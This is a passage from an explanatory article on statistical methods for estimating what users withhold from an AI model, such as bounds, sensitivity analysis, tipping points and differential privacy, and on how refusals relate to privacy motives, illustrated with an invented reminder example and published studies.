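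The procedure still needs a large sample and rests on assumptions, including that the incentive affects only disclosure. In simulations where a valid set of background characteristics existed, it found the right set in 1.1% of trials with 500 people, 57.7% with 2,500 and 93.0% with 10,000. A popular assistant could easily reach samples of that size. The treatment might be an optional bedtime routine, and the incentive might be a free month of service, offered to randomly chosen users if they leave the evening record on.

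### Modelling the missingness

Even a flexible model may not be able to learn the reasons for withholding from existing data alone. Xie and colleagues built a neural network with latent variables, which are unobserved factors that the model infers from patterns in the data. One set of factors generates the values, and a separate set helps explain which values are missing. They prove that the full distribution is identified, but the proof requires a version of the no self-censoring assumption, that a value does not affect whether it is itself missing, given the other values and the latent factors.

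They also tested the model where this assumption was false, on six public datasets from which they removed values partly through self-censoring. Its errors were 2% to 11% lower than those of the best competing method. They suggest that correlations between the variables may explain this result. Self-censoring does less damage when the model can predict the hidden preference almost exactly from the user's other records.

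The improvement almost disappeared on the Yahoo song ratings described earlier, where Xie and colleagues acknowledge that self-censoring is likely. The model's root-mean-square error on randomly chosen songs was 1.181 stars, compared with 1.182 and 1.187 for two other neural methods that lack its identification result.

When several explanations for the gaps are plausible, developers can check which one fits the observed data best. *Selecting among Missingness Models for Sequential Outcomes with Nonignorable Nonresponse* (Wang, Liu and Luo, 2026) considers two outcomes measured at different times. Suppose an assistant asks a user about their evening preferences in January and their weekend preferences in June. In one of the paper's models, the chance that the user answers in June depends on whether they answered in January. In the other, it depends on their evening preference, even if they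 didn't reveal it. Both models also allow the weekend preference to affect whether the user discloses it. The models are identifiable because they use background characteristics as a shadow variable for the later outcome.

The procedure first tests whether the observed data can distinguish the two fitted models, and compares their fit only if the data can. In simulations where one of the models was correct, it selected that model in 91.5% to 98.5% of trials with 1,000 people and in every trial with 2,000 or more. Wang and colleagues also applied it to 14,125 participants in a study of Job Corps, a US training programme. It favoured the model in which not answering the earlier survey question affected whether a person responded later. The choice of model made little difference to one main result. The estimated gap in weekly earnings between people with and without a qualification was $54.52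 under one model and $53.48 under the other.

A better fit does not show that a model is correct. In another simulation, both the earlier refusal and the earlier preference affected the later response, so neither model was right. When the later outcome was yes-or-no, the 95% intervals from one model contained the true value in about 92% of trials, compared with 61.5% to 67% for the other. Yet comparing their fit favored neither model in roughly 93% to 96% of trials.

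### Private answers from withholders

Some people who refuse to share a record might agree to send a noisy answer. Local differential privacy limits what such an answer can reveal. The user's device adds randomness to the answer before sending it, so that changing the true value can change the probability of any given report by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7.

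In the reminder example, each withholder's phone could report the true preference with probability 0.73 and the opposite with probability 0.27. If 68.4% of the reports are "quiet", the developer solves 0.73p + 0.27(1 − p) = 0.684 and again gets p = 0.9. The combined reports give a useful estimate even though each one is unreliable.

Chen, Hartmann and West (2022), in *Differentially Private Propensity Scores for Bias Correction*, extend this idea to richer data with a method called DiPPS. They describe a browser developer whose privacy-conscious users refuse to share usage statistics, which leads the developer to underestimate how many people use private browsing. DiPPS works as follows:

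1. The developer sorts the participants' data into clusters of similar users and sends the clustering model to the non-participants' devices.
2. Each device works out how well its user fits each cluster and returns one cluster label, chosen with some randomness.
3. The developer estimates from these labels how common each cluster is among non-participants and reweights the participants' data to match.

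The method assumes that participants and non-participants belong to the same clusters in different proportions. If people who hide their browsing differ from participants in the same cluster, reweighting cannot correct for that. The researchers tested DiPPS by splitting existing datasets into artificial participants and non-participants, for example by treating credit-card customers who defaulted as non-participants. At ε = 1, DiPPS reduced the distance between the estimated and true distributions for non-participants by 4% to 35%. The researchers describe the improvement as often only moderate.

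DiPPS requires non-participants to agree to send a noisy report. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave out people who will not share anything, even with a privacy guarantee, and note that ignoring this group will often cause bias. Suppose 200 of the 300 withholders agree to send a report, and the reports show that 180 of them want quiet. The preferences of the other 100 remain unknown, so the number who want quiet among all 300 could be from 180 to 280.

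### Estimating a group and profiling a person

Information that corrects an estimate for a group can also expose its members' individual preferences. Once the assistant has learned from the setup answers that 90% of withholders want quiet, it can apply Bayes' rule to each of them. For a withholder who said yes at setup, the probability of wanting quiet is 0.9 × 0.8 / 0.75 = 0.96. The table shows the proportion who want quiet in each group.

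| | Said yes at setup | Said no at setup |
|---|---|---|
| Sharers | 80% | 30% |
| Withholders | 96% | 72% |

The assistant may now be able to guess this preference with near certainty, even for someone who turned off the evening record to keep it private. The second column shows how much of the guess can come from turning off the record. If two users both said no to muting notifications, the assistant would give one a 30% chance of wanting quiet and the other 72%, only because the second turned off a record.

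Noisy reports do not remove this problem. Differential privacy limits how much the assistant can learn from a person's own report, but the assistant can still apply what it learned from other people's reports. It could still apply the group's 90% figure to someone who refused to send even a noisy report.

In the invented example, the message persuaded about 100 people who would otherwise have withheld the record. An experiment like this is more informative when more people change their decision, which gives a developer a reason to make requests more persuasive or repeat them. Some users may share only to make the requests stop. Randomising the wording of the first request puts less pressure on users because nobody has to refuse twice.

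A developer can estimate a figure for a population without profiling the people in it. The developer could use the overall figure of 69% to choose a default reminder time for everyone or to correct the training data for a general model, and neither use requires the assistant to know which users withheld the record. Profiling begins when the assistant combines a user's refusal with their setup answer to decide whether to send them a reminder tonight. A special default for all withholders is closer to profiling than it may appear, because it treats each of the 300 people differently for refusing, even if the assistant never calculates an individual probability.

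## Choosing well when the hidden value stays unknown

A developer may have no shadow variable, no experiment and no private answers from withholders. The assistant must still decide whether to send tonight's reminder to the 300 people who switched the record off. Let p be the proportion of them who want quiet. The developer can work out which values of p are possible and which action is best at each one, then choose a rule for cases where the possible values favour different actions.

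### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski proposed in 1989 that researchers begin by assuming nothing about the missing values. In the reminder example, 420 of the 1,000 users are sharers who want quiet. The total is 420 if no withholder wants quiet and 720 if all of them do. The proportion of all users who want quiet, θ, therefore satisfies:

0.42 ≤ θ = 0.42 + 0.30p ≤ 0.72

Manski (2026) shows in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that this range is as wide as the proportion of values that are missing, which is 30 percentage points here. Among only the users who withheld information, the range is 0% to 100%.

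The method also works for ratings. Chen and colleagues find the lowest possible average by setting every missing rating to the bottom of the scale, and the highest by setting them all to the top. If 70% of users rate a feature from 1 to 5 stars and their average is 4, the average over all users is between 3.1 and 4.3.

Economists call a quantity partially identified if the data and assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value. Identification is therefore not all-or-nothing, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains. But the range can be too wide to use. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) gives an example from US election polling in May 2024, when 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump. Because the response rate was below 1.4%, the worst-case range for his support was 0.7% to 99.4%. According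 to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds on surveys in 1953 and gave them up because they were often very conservative.

### Restrictions that narrow the range

Assumptions narrow the range, but Manski's law of decreasing credibility holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. This suggests trying weak assumptions first.

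One weak assumption, called monotone selection, is that people who want quiet are at least as likely as others to switch the record off. Then p is at least 60%, and between 60% and 72% of all users want quiet. The data cannot test this assumption. *An Evaluation of Bounding Approaches for Generalization* (2018) similarly assumes that schools that choose to join a study gain at least as much from the programme as those that don't. It acknowledges that arguments can only make the assumption plausible, and that the opposite may be true. If the withholders are mostly people embarrassed about being out every night, p is at most 60% and the range for all users is 42% to 60%. A developer who assumes the wrong direction will almost certainly get a range that excludes the true figure.

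Dominitz and Manski discuss a type of assumption called bounded variation, which limits how far withholders can differ from sharers without assuming the direction of the difference. If the difference is at most 20 percentage points, p is between 40% and 80%, and between 54% and 66% of all users want quiet.

A developer may also know something about why people withheld. Suppose 100 of the 300 switched off every record in the app at once, and the developer assumes their reasons had nothing to do with their evenings. About 60 of them then want quiet, and only the other 200 users' preferences remain uncertain. The share of all users who want quiet is then between 48% and 68%, or between 60% and 68% if the developer also assumes monotone selection for the other 200. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) similarly narrowed the bounds in a survey of HIV in Malawi by treating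 results lost through careless data collection, or because a person had moved, as unrelated to HIV status.

Often nobody knows which gaps are related to the hidden value. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an upper limit on the proportion of such gaps is still useful. In its invented example, a treatment raises the risk of an outcome by about 17 percentage points, and about 21% of outcomes are missing. The worst-case range for the effect is −7 to 35 points. It narrows to about 0 to 33 if people whose gaps are related to the outcome have at least as high a risk as people with observed outcomes. If it is also true that at most 80% of the gaps are related to the outcome, the range narrows to 3 to 29, so the treatment must raise the risk.

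Some plausible assumptions add no information. In *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, Manski and Pepper assume that average wages do not fall as scores on an aptitude test rise. They find that this assumption has little effect alone but gives fairly tight bounds when combined with others of the same kind. In the reminder example, the equivalent might be that users who asked at setup to mute notifications are at least as likely to want quiet as those who did not. The worst-case ranges are 52% to 87% for the first group and 24% to 45% for the second. Every pair of values in those ranges already satisfies the assumption, so it does not narrow either range.

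These methods are still rare in machine learning. Dominitz and Manski found no published work in the field that uses weak assumptions to obtain a range, and they report that researchers usually assume data are missing at random (MAR). Chen and colleagues' ranges for customer satisfaction are a recent exception.

### Sensitivity analysis

Instead of limiting p directly, a developer can describe how far withholders differ from sharers with one number and recalculate the result as that number changes. Odds are convenient for this. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so sharers' odds of wanting quiet are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Let g be withholders' odds divided by sharers' odds. Then:

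p = 1.5g / (1 + 1.5g)

| g | Withholders who want quiet | All users who want quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 20% | 48% |
| 1/3 | 33% | 52% |
| 2/3 | 50% | 57% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 4/3 | 67% | 62% |
| 6 | 90% | 69% |

MAR corresponds to g = 1, and g = 6 gives the earlier world B.

Real datasets also contain other features X, such as the type of device. Delta adjustment, a method based on the pattern-mixture model, handles them as follows:

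1. The developer fits a model that predicts sharers' preferences from X, using the logarithm of the odds.
2. For each withholder, the developer adds a fixed number δ to the predicted log-odds. This multiplies the odds by e^δ, which is g.
3. The developer fills the gaps by multiple imputation, drawing from the adjusted predictions.
4. The developer repeats the procedure with other values of δ.

*Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* (Leacy, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) applied this to a survey in Zambia that offered adults an HIV test. About 32% had no test result, close to the proportion of withholders in the reminder example. The worst-case range for HIV prevalence was 11.7% to 43.5%. The estimate was 18.1% under MAR and 24.9% assuming people without a result had five times the odds of HIV. The researchers also let g depend on what people said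 about earlier tests. Setting g to 5 for people who reported a negative result or would not disclose their result, and to 1 for everyone else, gave an estimate of 21.3%.

Andrea Rotnitzky, James Robins and Daniel Scharfstein developed a related approach in the late 1990s, known as exponential tilting. It multiplies sharers' probability of each value y by e^(ηy), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

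P(y | R = 0) ∝ P(y | R = 1) × e^(ηy)

For a yes-or-no preference, this is the same as delta adjustment, with η = δ. At g = 6, the weights are 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 for quiet and 0.4 for the alternative, so the probability of quiet is 3.6/4 = 90%. For star ratings, a negative η makes low ratings more common among withholders without producing impossible values such as zero stars.

*Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022) shows that a tilt also describes how a hidden value affects selection. In the reminder example, the odds of withholding are g times as high for people who want quiet as for other people. At g = 6, the odds are 270/420 ≈ 0.64 for people who want quiet and 30/280 ≈ 0.11 for the rest. A developer can therefore read g as either a difference between two groups or the strength of self-censoring.

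*Semiparametric regression for repeated outcomes with nonignorable nonresponse* (Rotnitzky, Robins and Scharfstein, 1998) covers repeated measurements that some people did not provide. Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins (1999) varied the selection parameter instead of estimating it, because estimating it together with the average outcome may be difficult or impossible. They treated it as known, recalculated the result over a plausible range of values, and applied the method to an AIDS trial. In slides from a later talk, Robins (2015) describes the approach as a set of models centred on one in which the missingness is ignorable, which in the reminder example is the model with g = 1.

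Later researchers have used other tilts. *Handling Nonmonotone Missing Data with Available Complete-Case Missing Value Assumption* (2022) used one in which patients with lower blood sugar were more likely to have missing measurements. As the tilt became stronger, the estimated average blood sugar fell and the share of patients with controlled levels rose. *Emputation* (2026), which fills gaps with a neural network, tilts by squared distance from the expected value, which mainly changes the spread of the missing values. The paper's main findings held up, though its analysis suggested that dropping people with incomplete records could overstate statistical significance.

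### Tipping points

The developer needs to know p only well enough to choose an action. Suppose disturbing someone who wants quiet costs 2, and failing to remind someone who would have welcomed it costs 1. The average loss per withholder is 2p if the assistant sends the reminder and 1 − p if it stays silent. Silence is better when:

1 − p < 2p, or p > 1/3

At p = 1/3 the odds are 0.5, so the tipping point is g = 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. Sending is better only if withholders' odds of wanting quiet are less than a third of sharers' odds. Monotone selection rules this out, and so does the 20-point limit on the difference. A developer who accepts either assumption can therefore choose silence without estimating p more precisely. Silence would still be wrong if the withholders were mostly people who went out every night.

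Now suppose the reminders are about medication, and the losses are reversed. The average loss is p for sending and 2(1 − p) for silence. Silence is better only when p > 2/3, which puts the tipping point at g = 4/3. Under MAR the assistant should send the reminder, but a small amount of self-censoring is enough to make silence the better choice. Neither of the two assumptions determines which choice is better, because both allow values of g on either side of 4/3.

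The best choice can be sensitive to the value of g even when choosing wrongly adds little loss. If the true g is 1.5, about 69% of withholders want quiet, and the average loss is 0.69 for sending and 0.62 for silence. If the true g is 6, the average loss is 0.90 for sending and 0.20 for silence.

Clinical researchers use tipping points when patients drop out of trials. *Clinical effectiveness of a digitally delivered balance program for older adults* found a 36% lower rate of falls among people who followed the programme, but 56 participants dropped out of the programme, compared with 32 from the control group. When the researchers assigned the worst possible outcomes to everyone who left the programme, it appeared to nearly triple the fall rate. The tipping point was much more informative, because it showed that the benefit would lose statistical significance only if those 56 people had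 an average of at least two falls each, compared with 0.6 among those who stayed. The researchers considered such a high average implausible.

### Three decision rules

If the plausible range includes the tipping point, the developer needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Suppose the developer of the medication reminders thinks g could plausibly be anywhere from 2/3 to 6, which would mean that between 50% and 90% of withholders want quiet.

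A Bayesian developer assigns a probability to each value of g and minimises the expected loss. For simplicity, let g be 2/3 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/2 and 6 with probability 1/4. The average value of p is then:

0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.65

Sending the reminder has an expected loss of 0.65 and staying silent has an expected loss of 0.70, so the assistant sends it. The developer has to average p rather than g, because the average of g is about 2.2, which corresponds to p = 0.76 and would wrongly favour silence.

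Under minimax loss, the assistant ignores these probabilities and chooses the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. Manski describes the same rule in terms of welfare, where it is called maximin. Minimax regret does this with regret, the extra loss compared with the best action for the true value of p. If p is 0.9, the loss is 0.90 from sending and 0.20 from silence, so the regret from sending is 0.70. If p is 0.5, the regret from silence is 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50.

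| Rule | Send | Stay silent | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, with the probabilities above | 0.65 | 0.70 | Send |
| Worst loss | 0.90 | 1.00 | Send |
| Worst regret | 0.70 | 0.50 | Stay silent |

With the original losses, silence is the best choice under all three rules. Sending is then a dominated action, meaning that silence has a lower loss at every plausible value of p.

The Bayesian result depends on the prior. If the developer moves a quarter of the probability from g = 1 to g = 6, the average p becomes 0.725 and silence is better. Dominitz and Manski object that researchers seldom have a credible basis for choosing such probabilities. Leacy and colleagues note that policy-makers may still find the Bayesian approach attractive because it gives a single answer. In Morandi and Viswanathan's work on thumbs-up feedback, described earlier, the prior helped only when it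 was roughly right.

Minimax loss has a different weakness. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that in a broad class of problems a maximin decision-maker can ignore all the data. This happens in the reminder example if p may be anything from 0% to 100%, because the worst loss is then 1 for sending a medication reminder and 2 for silence, whatever proportion of sharers want quiet. Minimax regret also leads to sending the reminder in this extreme case. Both rules become more useful once the developer can defend a narrower range for p.

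The assistant could also treat withholders differently from one another. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) explains that when neither of two treatments is better under every possible distribution of the missing data, minimax regret randomly assigns some people to each. With the range of 50% to 90%, the assistant would send the medication reminder to 5/12 of the withholders, or 125 people, which lowers the worst regret from 0.50 to 0.29. Minimax loss also leads to a split here, with 200 people receiving the reminder.

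Manski recommends such splits because they avoid relying entirely on one choice. That argument is weaker for an assistant than for a health service. A health service can see how its patients respond and adjust, but these users switched off the record that would show their reactions. The split also leaves each person's treatment to chance. If a developer has good evidence for a range but not for the probabilities within it, minimax regret without a split is easier to defend.

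### What asking is worth

Further information could tell the developer what proportion of withholders want quiet, or what one particular person wants. These have different values.

Learning the proportion is useful only if it might change the action. With the original costs and the range above, silence is best at every value of p, so the proportion is worth nothing for this decision. With the reversed costs and the first prior, the developer who learns p would send the reminder at 50% or 60% and stay silent at 90%. The expected loss would be:

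0.25 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.475

For each reminder, this is 0.175 lower than the 0.65 without the information, or 52.5 lower across the 300 withholders. A developer could weigh that reduction against what it would take to collect noisy private answers.

Learning what each person wants is useful even when the proportion is known, because any single policy for the whole group is wrong for some people. If everyone answered truthfully, the assistant could reduce the loss to zero, a gain of 0.65 per person with the reversed costs and 0.35 with the original ones, before subtracting the burden of asking. If only half of the withholders answered, and their preference didn't affect whether they answered, the average gain would halve.

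Wang and colleagues' system counts a question's benefit across all future tasks because one answer can guide many later reminders. Asking also makes the decision depend less on g, since the assistant doesn't have to guess for the people who answer. But asking may be a heavy burden on someone who has already switched off a record on the same subject, and whether the question respects that refusal is a separate issue.

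### Where a plausible range comes from

Developers can ask experts, such as people who study privacy settings, how many of every ten withholders they would expect to want quiet. Answers between five and nine correspond to values of g from 2/3 to 6. *Semi-Parametric Methods of Handling Missing Data in Mortal Cohorts under Non-Ignorable Missingness* discusses the case for describing selection with very few parameters, so that experts can express their beliefs meaningfully. The aim is only to report an analysis that reflects those beliefs reasonably well, not to find the true value.

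Past audits provide firmer evidence. Leacy and colleagues based their range partly on a study in Malawi that offered people HIV tests in three consecutive years and showed how often those with a known earlier result refused the next test. They adjusted the figures for differences between the two populations and combined them with expert opinion. People who had never been tested were the most difficult group, since some might refuse because they thought they were at low risk and others because they feared the result. For this group they used values from 0.75 to 1.33, but suggested that 0.5 to 2 might also be reasonable.

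An assistant's developer could use evidence from an earlier study in which some withholders later agreed to reveal their preferences. Dominitz and Manski similarly suggest that pollsters follow up with nonrespondents and compare the findings with election results. They caution that past evidence is useful only if it is good and conditions have stayed stable. A redesigned settings menu, for example, could change who switches the record off.

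Sometimes another source gives the overall figure. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) uses outside knowledge of how common an outcome is in the target population to limit the tilt. If a reliable survey found that 60% to 66% of all the assistant's users wanted quiet, p would be between 60% and 80%, and g between 1 and about 2.7. The survey would have to reach people who withhold information from the assistant, but some of them might refuse the survey too.

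Observed features can serve as a benchmark. Rubinstein and colleagues suggest using them to predict the missing outcomes and seeing how far the predictions differ from the observed outcomes. In the reminder example, 75% of withholders had asked at setup to mute notifications. If they want quiet as often as sharers who gave the same setup answer (80% for yes and 30% for no), then:

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.675

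This corresponds to g ≈ 1.4, just above the tipping point for medication reminders. In the previous section, the same setup answers gave 90% under the shadow-variable assumption. The developer cannot tell from the data which assumption is right, so 1.4 is only a guide to the strength of the reasons they can already see.

Having hundreds of features does not by itself justify keeping the range close to g = 1. Some of the features must capture the user's reason for withholding the preference, and hundreds of details about a device may be unrelated to a reason such as embarrassment. The statistician Donald Rubin argued in 1977 that as researchers record more background variables, they should become more confident that those variables capture the differences between respondents and nonrespondents. Manski replied that this has no general foundation, and that values can be MAR given some variables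 but not after adding another.

Setting g = 1 is an assumption, as is choosing a range for g, but the single value hides the uncertainty that a range shows. A sceptic might still object that the range is arbitrary and that a developer could choose one to get the desired result. Some people defend g = 1 as the simplest choice, but Manski says he knows of no serious reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

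Clinical trials limit manipulation by fixing the analysis in advance. *Statistical analysis plan for the COMPARE trial* uses delta adjustment, as a US National Research Council panel recommended in 2010. It commits the researchers to calling the results equivocal if plausible values of delta overturn them. *Comparison of bone augmentation techniques in the mandibular posterior region*, a protocol for a dental trial, specifies four reductions, from 0.25 to 1 millimetre, in the bone growth assumed for patients in the favoured group whose results are missing. The researchers will then increase the reduction in steps of 0.1 millimetres until the conclusion changes. A developer could likewise publish the costs, the range and the decision rule before running the analysis.

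A tipping point doesn't depend on the range. With the original costs it is 1/3 whatever anyone believes about withholders, so a critic who wants the assistant to send the reminder has to argue that the true g is below 1/3. Judgment is still necessary. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, which covers health questionnaires that patients fill in themselves, advises against fixed numerical thresholds and recommends comparing the tipping point with the smallest difference that matters to patients. The objection is stronger for the medication reminders, because their tipping point of 4/3 is so close to MAR that a small change to the range can decide the answer. A developer who narrows the range to exclude 4/3 needs evidence for the change.

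## What a refusal reveals depends on the reason for it

Evidence about why people withhold information can help narrow down what they withheld. An assistant usually sees the same change of setting whether a user is hiding a liking for quiet evenings or objects to all records on principle, so how much it can infer from a refusal depends on how common each motive is.

### Several motives behind one switch

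By Bayes' rule, a refusal multiplies the odds that a user wants quiet by a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(R = 0 | Y = 1) / P(R = 0 | Y = 0)

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a user who wants quiet switches the record off, divided by the chance that a user who doesn't want quiet switches it off. If the ratio is 1, the refusal carries no information about whether the user wants quiet.

Suppose two motives operate independently. A general taste for privacy makes a proportion a of all users switch the record off, whatever they prefer. The wish to hide a preference for quiet makes a proportion b of those who have it do the same. Someone who wants quiet then leaves the record on only if neither motive moves them, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − b). Therefore:

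LR = [1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)] / a = 1 + b(1 − a)/a

Suppose 60% of all users want quiet, whereas in the earlier tables 60% was the figure for sharers only. The odds that a user wants quiet are then 1.5 before the assistant considers the refusal. Suppose also that b is 30%.

| | Taste for privacy moves 10% | Taste for privacy moves 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of switching off, if the user wants quiet | 37% | 58% |
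| Chance of switching off, if the user does not | 10% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.7 | 1.45 |
| Odds of wanting quiet after a refusal | 5.55 | 2.18 |
| Probability of wanting quiet after a refusal | 85% | 69% |

The wish to hide is equally strong in both columns, but the second includes many more people who would have switched the record off anyway. About 62% of withholders in the first column switched it off only to hide their preference, compared with 21% in the second.

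About 51% of sharers want quiet in both columns, so their preferences do not help to tell the columns apart. The proportion of users who withhold does differ, at 26% and 51%. But as in the earlier example of the two worlds, the sharers' preferences and the proportion of users who withhold are not enough to determine the three unknowns, which here are a, b and the proportion of all users who want quiet. World A results if a is 30% and nobody hides anything, and world B results if a is about 10% and b is about 33%.

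Other motives can push the ratio below 1. Suppose embarrassment about being out every night makes half of the users who do not want quiet switch the record off, while the other numbers stay as in the first column. The ratio is then 0.37/0.55, or about 0.67, so a refusal lowers the probability of wanting quiet from 60% to 50%. An uneven taste for privacy can also lower it. If that taste leads 10% of the people who want quiet and 40% of the others to switch the record off, a refusal lowers the probability to 58%, even though only the people who want quiet are hiding anything.

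### Intrinsic and instrumental preferences

Economists distinguish between an intrinsic preference for privacy, which is wanting it for its own sake, and an instrumental preference, which comes from what others would do with the information, such as charge a higher price. Lin measured the two separately in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* (2021; final version in *Marketing Science*, 2022).

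Lin's starting point is a firm that uses customers' data to set personal discounts. A customer shares if:

P − c − [T(0) − T(d)] > 0

P is what the firm pays for the data, and c is the customer's intrinsic preference for privacy. T(d) is the discount the firm gives after it sees the data d, and T(0) is the discount it gives everyone who refuses. The difference in brackets is the instrumental preference, which is negative for "high types", here the price-sensitive customers, who would get a larger discount if the firm saw their data.

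For example, the firm might pay $3 for the data and give discounts of $10 to high types, $2 to low types and $6 to people who refuse. A high type gains $7 by sharing, so only someone who values privacy at more than $7 refuses. A low type loses $1 by sharing, so they refuse unless they like sharing for its own sake. If everyone has the same small intrinsic preference, only low types refuse, and the firm can treat a refusal as a sign of a low type. This is the reasoning behind "if you have nothing to hide, you have nothing to fear". It fails if many high types value privacy at more than $7. In slides from 2020, Lin gives the example of car insurance, where risky drivers have a financial reason to hide their location data, but safe drivers may dislike sharing it more.

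T(0) also depends on who refuses, and this can set off unraveling, which the next section describes.

### An experiment that recorded the answers first

Studying who withholds what requires knowing the withheld answers, which Lin obtained with a two-stage design. Members of an online survey panel first answered what appeared to be an ordinary market research survey about smartwatches. It asked about their plans to buy digital devices and about personal details such as income, age and number of children. They could reply "prefer not to say", but did not yet know they would be asked to share their answers with a company.

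On the next screen, they received a request to share their answers with a smartwatch manufacturer that did not actually exist. They could tick each item separately or leave it blank, and could no longer change their answers. The analysis covers 2,583 people.

Participants received one of two offers at random. In one group, each shared item added one percentage point to the chance of winning a gift card, whatever the answer was, so refusals in this group measure intrinsic preferences. In the other group, the chance of winning also rose for people whose data showed a high income or a plan to buy a device, and fell for people whose data showed the opposite. The difference between the groups measures instrumental preferences.

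When the reward was zero, the proportion of people who shared each item ranged from 29% for number of children to 50% for gender. When each shared item was worth about 33 cents on average, the range was 53% to 70%. Lin then fitted a model to these choices to estimate how much each person would need to be paid to share an item if only intrinsic preferences mattered.

| | Mean | Median | Middle 95% of people |
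|---|---|---|---|
| Number of children | $2.37 | $2.07 | $1.22 to $4.31 |
| Income | $1.87 | $1.55 | $0.94 to $3.82 |
| Purchase intent | $1.83 | $1.35 | $0.40 to $5.08 |
| Zip code | $0.99 | $0.80 | −$0.16 to $2.92 |
| Gender | $0.14 | $0.01 | −$1.04 to $2.19 |

A negative value means the person would share without payment. The mean total for all the items is $10.34 per person, but a firm would have to pay $29.72 to reach the 97.5th percentile. These figures may be too low for the general public, because people who join survey panels are probably more willing than most to share personal details.

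The wide spread matters for inference because, when intrinsic preferences vary more than instrumental ones, people refuse for reasons that have little to do with the content of their data. Personal characteristics also explained little of the variation; in the group with the flat reward, their correlations with sharing were all between −0.11 and 0.13.

Lin concludes that people with higher incomes tended to withhold their income, while people with lower purchase intent tended to withhold their intent. The evidence for the first claim is weak. The average income of people who shared it did not differ significantly from the average for all participants, either under the flat reward (p = 0.33) or when the reward depended on the data (p = 0.29). When the reward depended on the data, the sharers' average was, if anything, higher. Lin argues that two motives cancelled out, because wealthier people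 had more to gain from sharing their income but a stronger intrinsic reluctance to do so. The paper is inconsistent about that reluctance, however. Strong intrinsic preferences are correlated with higher income in the raw data, but people with such preferences are described as less wealthy in the discussion of the fitted model. For purchase intent, people who shared had higher intent than average when the reward depended on it, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.065). The experiment therefore provides better evidence for the size and spread of intrinsic preferences than for any claim about which income group withholds.

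Participants seemed to understand the incentives. Revealing a type one step higher raised the chance of winning by 2 percentage points, and the model estimated that they expected an increase of 2.1 points for income and 1.9 for purchase intent, although both intervals were wide. If people respond to actual consequences, their reasons for refusing will change when a company changes how it uses the data. If a developer started using the evening record to set prices, some users would have a new reason to switch it off, and a likelihood ratio estimated before the change would no longer apply.

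### How much a refusal improves a prediction

Lin also simulated a firm that sells a smartwatch at a personal price for each customer, and calculated what it could gain from knowing who had refused to share data. With complete data, the best prices averaged $199.05. When a model used only the shared data and filled each gap with the sharers' average, its prices averaged $179.22. Adding an indicator for each refusal raised the average price to $194.26, which corrected most of the error in that average.

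Adding the indicators barely changed profits. Compared with having complete data, the firm earned $2,441 less per 1,000 customers without the indicators and $2,384 less with them. That improvement of about 2% is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Predictions became slightly better for customers who had shared nothing and slightly worse for those who had shared everything.

A refusal can show how withholders differ from sharers on average, but it cannot distinguish one withholder from another. In the reminder example with the weaker taste for privacy, the assistant can raise its estimate that a user wants quiet from 60% to 85% when the user withholds, but the estimate is the same for every withholder. If it treats them all as wanting quiet, it is wrong for 15% of them. With the stronger taste for privacy, it is wrong for 31%, and the refusal adds little to what it already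 knew.

A firm can also do worse by assuming the wrong motive. Lin simulated a firm that assumed everyone who withheld their income had the lowest income. It greatly overestimated the number of low-income customers, even when the financial reasons for hiding a low income were as large on average as the intrinsic preference for privacy.

### Patterns of refusal in the 1940 census

Lin separated the motives by changing the incentives. Without an experiment, researchers can compare the people who withhold information with those who would be expected to under each motive. *Demand for Privacy from the U.S. Government* (Cullen and Nicholas, 2026) does this for the 1940 US census, the first to ask people for their annual wages. Refusing to answer was a crime, but the Census Bureau did not enforce the penalties. Of wage earners aged 25 to 65, 5.1% (about 1.2 million people) did not give the census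 worker an amount.

They considered three motives:

- People who worry about what others will think should withhold if their income stands out, whether it is high or low.
- People who value privacy for its own sake should be more common where voters opposed the question on principle. Cullen and Nicholas used the Republican share of the vote to identify these places, because Republicans led the opposition.
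- People who fear the government should withhold more if they belong to a group at risk of detention or the seizure of property.

The data fit the first motive best. People in the top and bottom tenths of predicted income withheld nearly twice as often as other people. Withholding was also more common in counties with greater inequality, but not answering a question about education was not. People withheld more often when the census worker's home was worth much more or much less than their own. Among people of the same gender as the census worker, a 10% larger gap in home value was associated with a 3.6% higher rate of withholding.

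Past exposure also mattered. In 1924 and 1925, newspapers in some counties published the names and tax payments of local people. In 1940, people aged 40 to 65 were about a quarter more likely to withhold their income in the counties where these newspapers had the highest circulation, with no visible effect where circulation was low or moderate.

The Republican vote was almost unrelated to withholding. Japanese and Mexican residents at higher risk from the authorities withheld less often than those at lower risk, which Cullen and Nicholas attribute to pressure to comply. A low refusal rate therefore does not prove that people are comfortable sharing.

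The finding of little intrinsic motive may not contradict Lin, because the two studies measured it differently. A county's vote is a crude measure of its residents' feelings about privacy, and Lin found that even individual characteristics predicted those feelings poorly. A taste for privacy spread evenly across the country would raise withholding everywhere, so this method could not detect it. It would appear in the formula above only as a larger a.

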